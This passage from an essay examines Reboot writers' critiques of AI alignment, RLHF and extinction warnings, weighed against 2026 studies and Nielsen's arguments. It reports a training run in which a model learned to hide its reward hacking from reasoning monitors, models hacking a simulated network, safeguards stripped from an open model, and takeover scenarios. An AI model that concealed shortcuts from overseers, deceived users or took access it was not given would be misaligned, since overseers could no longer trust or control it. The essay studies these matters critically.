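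Others have since made similar criticisms. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describe ordinary RLHF as compressing people's varied judgements into "a single majoritarian compromise".

Comparisons can mislead even when raters agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues considered a model that cannot tell three questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. The table adds illustrative numbers to their example. A strategy earns two Borda points on a question where it is best, one where it is second best and none where it is worst.

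| Strategy | Value on question 1 | Value on question 2 | Value on question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Option C does the most good overall, but it never comes first, so RLHF picks A. Careful reasoning, in which the model keeps rechecking its work, can lose for the same reason, because it looks clumsy on easy questions and helps only on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues proved that no training method that relies on comparisons alone can avoid this problem in the worst case, even with unlimited data and raters who make no mistakes. They suggested asking people for actual scores.

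This result shows a limit on what RLHF can do for reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence against using RLHF for safety. Dai and her co-authors listed safety training among the tasks at which RLHF had historically succeeded.

### Sounding good and being good

Dai had been more dismissive in her 2023 essay. She wrote that these methods solve a surface problem and leave alone a model's fundamental capabilities, which were what people had originally feared. In her view, they produce a chatbot that "sounds good" but may not be good. Even the principles behind Claude were worded in terms of which answer "indicates" or "implies" that the AI has good goals.

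Dai ran a small test of her own, asking ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student, a woman whose name began with M. One named her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. Dai used the answers to argue that a model can avoid slurs while still representing stereotypes internally. But the stereotypes appeared in the answers themselves, so the example shows that training missed a fault in what the models wrote, not that training can fix only what they write.

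More recent evidence from Google fits her claim better. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) highlighted the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. Words related to hacking became 61% less common, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

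The model learned to sound better without behaving better, which is what Dai had warned about. But this was one small run, and it penalised the model's reasoning, whereas ordinary RLHF mostly judges answers. Google also drew a sensible lesson from the run, which Dragan and Popa (2026) cite in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

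There is also good evidence against Dai's claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, which Dai had named as ways people expect AI to cause a catastrophe. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests, and the researchers then evaluated the methods on another test that the agents had never seen. In all ten cases, models trained with the top method did better on the unseen test than the untrained model. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

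Many of these methods are closely related to RLHF. For power-seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, usually without a separate preference model. The power-seeking tests measured whether a model would take covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage, so a polite tone alone was not enough to do well on them.

Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Behaviour improved even though they were trying to leave capabilities unchanged. Dai may therefore be right that preference training does little to a model's capabilities, and Zhao and colleagues reported a growing consensus that this stage of training mostly reinforces what a model has already learned. But that doesn't make the training superficial, because a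 powerful model can become safer if it is less inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are imperfect substitutes for real use, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also can't improve a model's score on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic employs one of the study's authors and funded another through a fellowship. But the researchers published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can do the kind of checking that Hao recommended.

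### Products and safety

It seemed "a bit too coincidental" to Dai that the main lines of alignment research were so good for building products. She did not want OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, and she didn't think alignment research was easy or worthless. She accepted that its methods might help with concrete harms, and that the companies might both sell products and prevent catastrophes.

A method can be useful for safety even if it also helps sell a product, and the sales give companies a reason to pay for it. Customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts, leaks private information or obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document, and all three are among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues worked on. A business also has good reason to avoid an AI agent that deceives it.

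In a footnote, Dai also limited the comparison by setting aside safety research on how models work internally, on making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions and on detecting malicious inputs. The coincidence she described therefore applies only to one family of methods, and some of the work she left out has a less obvious connection to sales.

The incentive is weaker for faults that customers cannot see. Someone reading the model's reasoning in Google's experiment would have seen fewer mentions of cheating and might well have thought the model had improved. Google checked the solutions and found that it had not. Dai's case would be stronger with evidence that companies neglect such checks, but she argues mostly from their incentives.

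## What did Reboot writers say about extinction, present harms and power?

Jessica Dai ended "The Artificiality of Alignment" by asking how to prevent extinction, since she doubted that AI companies' alignment research would do it. She thought people worried too much about how powerful AI might become and too little about how much power they were giving it.

Dai argued that the feared catastrophe, whether it involves power-seeking, reward hacking or deception, requires people to have already "decided to abdicate responsibility to an algorithm". She called the usual warning, that AI might kill us all if it becomes too powerful, a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because it leaves out the other conditions. People would also have to let algorithms reason for them about policy, business strategy or individual lives, and give AI systems direct access to things like the power grid and computing capacity.

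If she is right, ordinary institutions can do a lot to help prevent extinction. A hospital can't influence how quickly OpenAI's models improve, but it can refuse to let software set drug doses without a doctor's approval.

### Does alarm make people trust AI more?

Dai considered the argument about extinction itself "critihype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism of a technology that accepts, and so spreads, its promoters' claims about its power. She thought that frightening coverage makes AI seem capable enough for important decisions, so more institutions use it for them. This, she argued, produces the dependence on algorithms that an AI catastrophe would require, which is why she called the argument a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was then on an international policy and press tour, and Dai offered what she called a cynical reading of the tour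 as an advertisement for AI.

She also thought that the size of the threat shields alignment research from criticism. If the alternative is extinction, even misdirected research looks better than none, and if the problem is exceptionally hard, it seems best for the public to leave it to experts. In a footnote, she added that OpenAI thought AI might be capable enough to solve alignment by itself, which would mean delegating even the job of making AI safe to AI.

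Dai cites no survey of people who heard the warnings, and no institution that adopted an algorithm because of them. The warnings might also discourage adoption, since a manager who has read that AI systems may deceive their users has a reason not to let those systems handle the accounts. Both reactions probably happen, and her essay doesn't show which is more common.

Institutions were also delegating dangerous decisions long before newspapers covered AI extinction. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) lists guided missiles, which sometimes make fatal errors, and the trading algorithms that contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. He also cites the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which he says was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders, although most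 accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Nielsen uses these examples to show that people will cede power to machines, which Dai also fears. But the wish for speed or deterrence explains these cases well enough without critihype.

The warnings may be true even if they do work as advertising. Nielsen thinks the two sides disagree mainly because they sincerely hold different assumptions. He points out that many people who fear extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and that the sceptics also want to stay alive.

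### Jails and hospitals

Dai opened her essay by complaining that public discussion was "conflating speculative future danger with real present-day harms". She gave two examples of the harms she thought people should study, both from research on algorithms that advise on decisions.

The first comes from criminal justice, where an algorithm might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities. Suppose a jail holds 600 Black and 400 white people awaiting trial, and judges start releasing defendants whom an algorithm rates as low-risk. If 450 Black and 250 white people remain, anyone who tracked only the total would see a 30% drop and call the algorithm a success, even though the Black share has risen from 60% to 64%.

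Her other example is health care, where algorithms could in theory improve doctors' decisions, but the results depend on the organisation that uses them. A correct warning does little good if doctors get so many warnings that they stop reading them, or if the person who sees it has no authority to act.

Dai thought people dismiss such cases as local, even though they can be "existential, for the people involved" and offer lessons for bringing algorithms into any real decision. Someone who proposed to let AI run part of a power grid would face the same questions about whether the AI's recommendations are good, how they change what the human operators do, and what would count as an improvement. Dai wanted historians, sociologists, scholars of Black studies and activist groups to help answer these questions, because they have long asked who gets to take part in a decision and what makes it legitimate.

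The lessons carry over only partly. A jail's risk score may be biased, but it can't detect a check and change its output to pass. Dai herself listed deception among the dangers, and neither the jail nor the hospital example involves it. She had also complained that people confuse large AI models with statistical decision-making systems, yet her own examples are mostly about the latter. They are more useful as evidence of ordinary oversight failures, which would also matter in a catastrophe, since an institution that cannot tell whether its jail algorithm is fair is unlikely to catch a deceptive system.

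### Power that nobody hands over

When Dai criticised Bostrom's definition of alignment, she asked who "we" were. Her own argument has the same problem, because it depends on what happens "if we decide" to delegate, and usually nobody decides for everyone. A trading firm that requires a person to approve every trade will lose to one that doesn't, so it drops the requirement, and its competitors do the same for the same reason.

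Nielsen expects the same of AI agents in general. Personal assistants, military robots and trading systems all work "better", at least in the short run, when they can act by themselves, and the market rewards this more than it rewards safety. AI companies face the same pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 described its staff as understanding the risks well but being "locked in a race to get there first". Dai did take some account of markets, since she said that delegation would have to be "encouraged and incentivized". But if competition is the main cause, rules that bind all the competitors would help more than calmer newspaper coverage.

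Many people who expect an AI takeover reject her premise. They think a sufficiently capable system would not need anyone's trust because it could take what it needed, and that one team building such a system would be enough for a takeover, however cautious everyone else had been. There is some evidence that AI can gain access nobody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, though their safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

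This tested hacking ability, so it is not evidence that a model would attack a network on its own. Dai could also answer, correctly, that somebody still had to run the models and set them the task. But one careless or malicious person could do that, and it is a much smaller step than putting an algorithm in charge of the power grid.

Nielsen thinks the argument about whether AI will go rogue distracts people from a more basic danger. He imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task, to help it cause a pandemic, and the AI doing exactly what its users want. One real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo, tried to bring about the apocalypse in Japan in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with real scientific expertise, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed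 dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence these groups have mostly lacked.

He argues that a deep understanding of the world brings the power both to help and to harm, as quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and nuclear weapons. There may be an undiscovered "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, a possibility Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. A superintelligent AI might find such a recipe centuries early and put it within reach of people with little expertise. Companies can train their own models to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and open-source groups may want models that don't. The safeguards may also be easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. A reader commenting on Dai's essay had made a similar point, that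 nobody could solve alignment as long as more than one human desires power.

Nielsen concludes that much alignment work may be counterproductive. He argues that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. Dai had called alignment research product development in disguise. Nielsen largely agrees, but he also concludes that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

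Nielsen admits that nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, and he says reasoning about superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage. He also accepts that societies have coped with most new technologies by fixing problems as they arose, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. To show that alignment work does net harm, he would have to compare the danger it removes with the danger it brings forward. He has not measured this, and Dai did not measure critihype either. He is more persuasive on the narrower point that AI could be catastrophic even if people remain in full control of it. Dai noted that users may have bad intentions, but her account of extinction barely includes them.

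### Sun against the successors

By 2025, Jasmine Sun was hearing "reasonably often" in Silicon Valley that AGI will be so much smarter than people that they should hand over control and treat it as a worthy successor. People who held this view asked why language models that can ace the International Mathematical Olympiad shouldn't also be president and chief executive. In her talk on Reboot's new mission, Sun called this way of thinking "low-agency and anti-human". She had the same objection to the idea that settling Mars, or launching some new AI product, is humanity's natural endpoint, which people have a duty to bring about whether or not anyone wants it.

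Her account gives Dai's fear some support, since she reports on these people's beliefs. But it is anecdotal, and the people she describes seem impressed by AI rather than frightened of it, so ordinary hype explains their attitude better than critihype does.

Sun would object to AI governing even if it governed well, because she sees technology as "something we choose" and holds people responsible for the choice. Someone who cares only about results may not be persuaded, but they would still have to explain how people could correct their AI successor after a mistake.

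Sun also criticized effective accelerationism, complaining of "infinite e/acc memes" that dismiss anyone who mentions ethics, safety or sustainability as a "doomer decel", slang for someone who wants to slow technology down out of fear. Used this way, the label covers both Sun and people who want to ban superintelligence.

The new mission was also a response to bad arguments. Sun said that both hype and doom "deal in vague, sweeping proclamations", and that most people who expect AGI to cure cancer or start a world war tomorrow have never worked in medicine or military strategy. Reboot would look for writing by technologists because they know where tools work and fail. She defined technologists broadly, as anyone who shapes technology towards their own goals, including people who build small apps at home.

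Nielsen's talk contains a good example that supports her view and a good one against it. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which might evade immune defences and spread unchecked. Many of the scientists who had been working on the basic elements of mirror life explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. But Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Practical experience is a good guide to what today's tools can do, but it can badly mislead people about a new kind of tool.

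Sun now publishes essays on subjects such as AI populism and Chinese technology in her own newsletter, without outside editorial oversight, so the arguments in them are hers and not Reboot's.

### Safety advocates against the companies

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the supposed contest between AI ethics and alignment a "false binary" in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. That description fits Reboot's writers fairly well. They are closest to safety advocates in their views about AI companies, and Dai acknowledged that many people who fear extinction share her concern about OpenAI's and Anthropic's focus on products.

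In November 2026 some of these people publicly expressed their distrust of Anthropic. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also objects that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

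Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Émile Torres, a philosopher known for attacking longtermism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc. Dai, Sun and Triedman are not among the 90 or so names on the statement's website. Such a mixed coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its members clearly don't share a view of extinction.

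The share sale also bears on Dai's idea of critihype. The Center says that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. If so, the danger was also a selling point, much as Dai had suggested. The sale raised more than $81 billion, but that doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, because investors were also buying a business with products and customers. The signatories repeat the warning that such AI could escape human control, so by Dai's reasoning their statement is critihype too.

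Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when the departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, the company's own rules for when it should add protections or develop its models more slowly. The Center says Anthropic weakened this policy in February. The tests are a more substantial answer, but they don't address the complaint about racing. According to the researcher, staff justify the race by the theory that no rival would act as responsibly, but every company in a race can believe that about itself.

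### Control, priorities and odds

Reboot's writers and safety advocates both want people to stay in control of AI, but they expect people to lose control in different ways, which affects what they recommend. Dai feared that people would give control away, and limits on how they use AI could prevent that. But if an AI system can take control, such limits may come too late. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Sun believes people can choose which technologies to build, which is compatible with a ban. But in her 2021 manifesto she objected to refusing technology wholesale, and a ban on all frontier research comes close to that.

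They disagree more sharply about priorities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and not a Reboot writer, makes a complaint like Dai's, but specifically about Anthropic. She says that since its first safety policy the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Some harms fall under both concerns, however. Cybersecurity researchers say people have already misused Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data, which hurts people now and is also a small example of the misuse that Nielsen fears.

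Nielsen asks people working on AI safety whether they are making AI companies more powerful or strengthening governance and defences elsewhere in society. Dai would probably judge safety work the same way, since she ended her essay by warning against relying on "those who stand to gain the most" from widespread AI.

The widest disagreement may be over how likely extinction is, but it is hard to measure because neither Dai nor Sun gives a number. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%, according to the magazine Arc. Those figures are extreme even among people who worry about extinction, and far above the one in six that Luke Sallmen attributed to the average longtermist. Dai called the danger speculative without calling it impossible, so readers cannot tell whether she would put it at one in a thousand or one in twenty. That difference matters a great deal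 for setting priorities, and arguing about who profits from the warnings cannot settle it.
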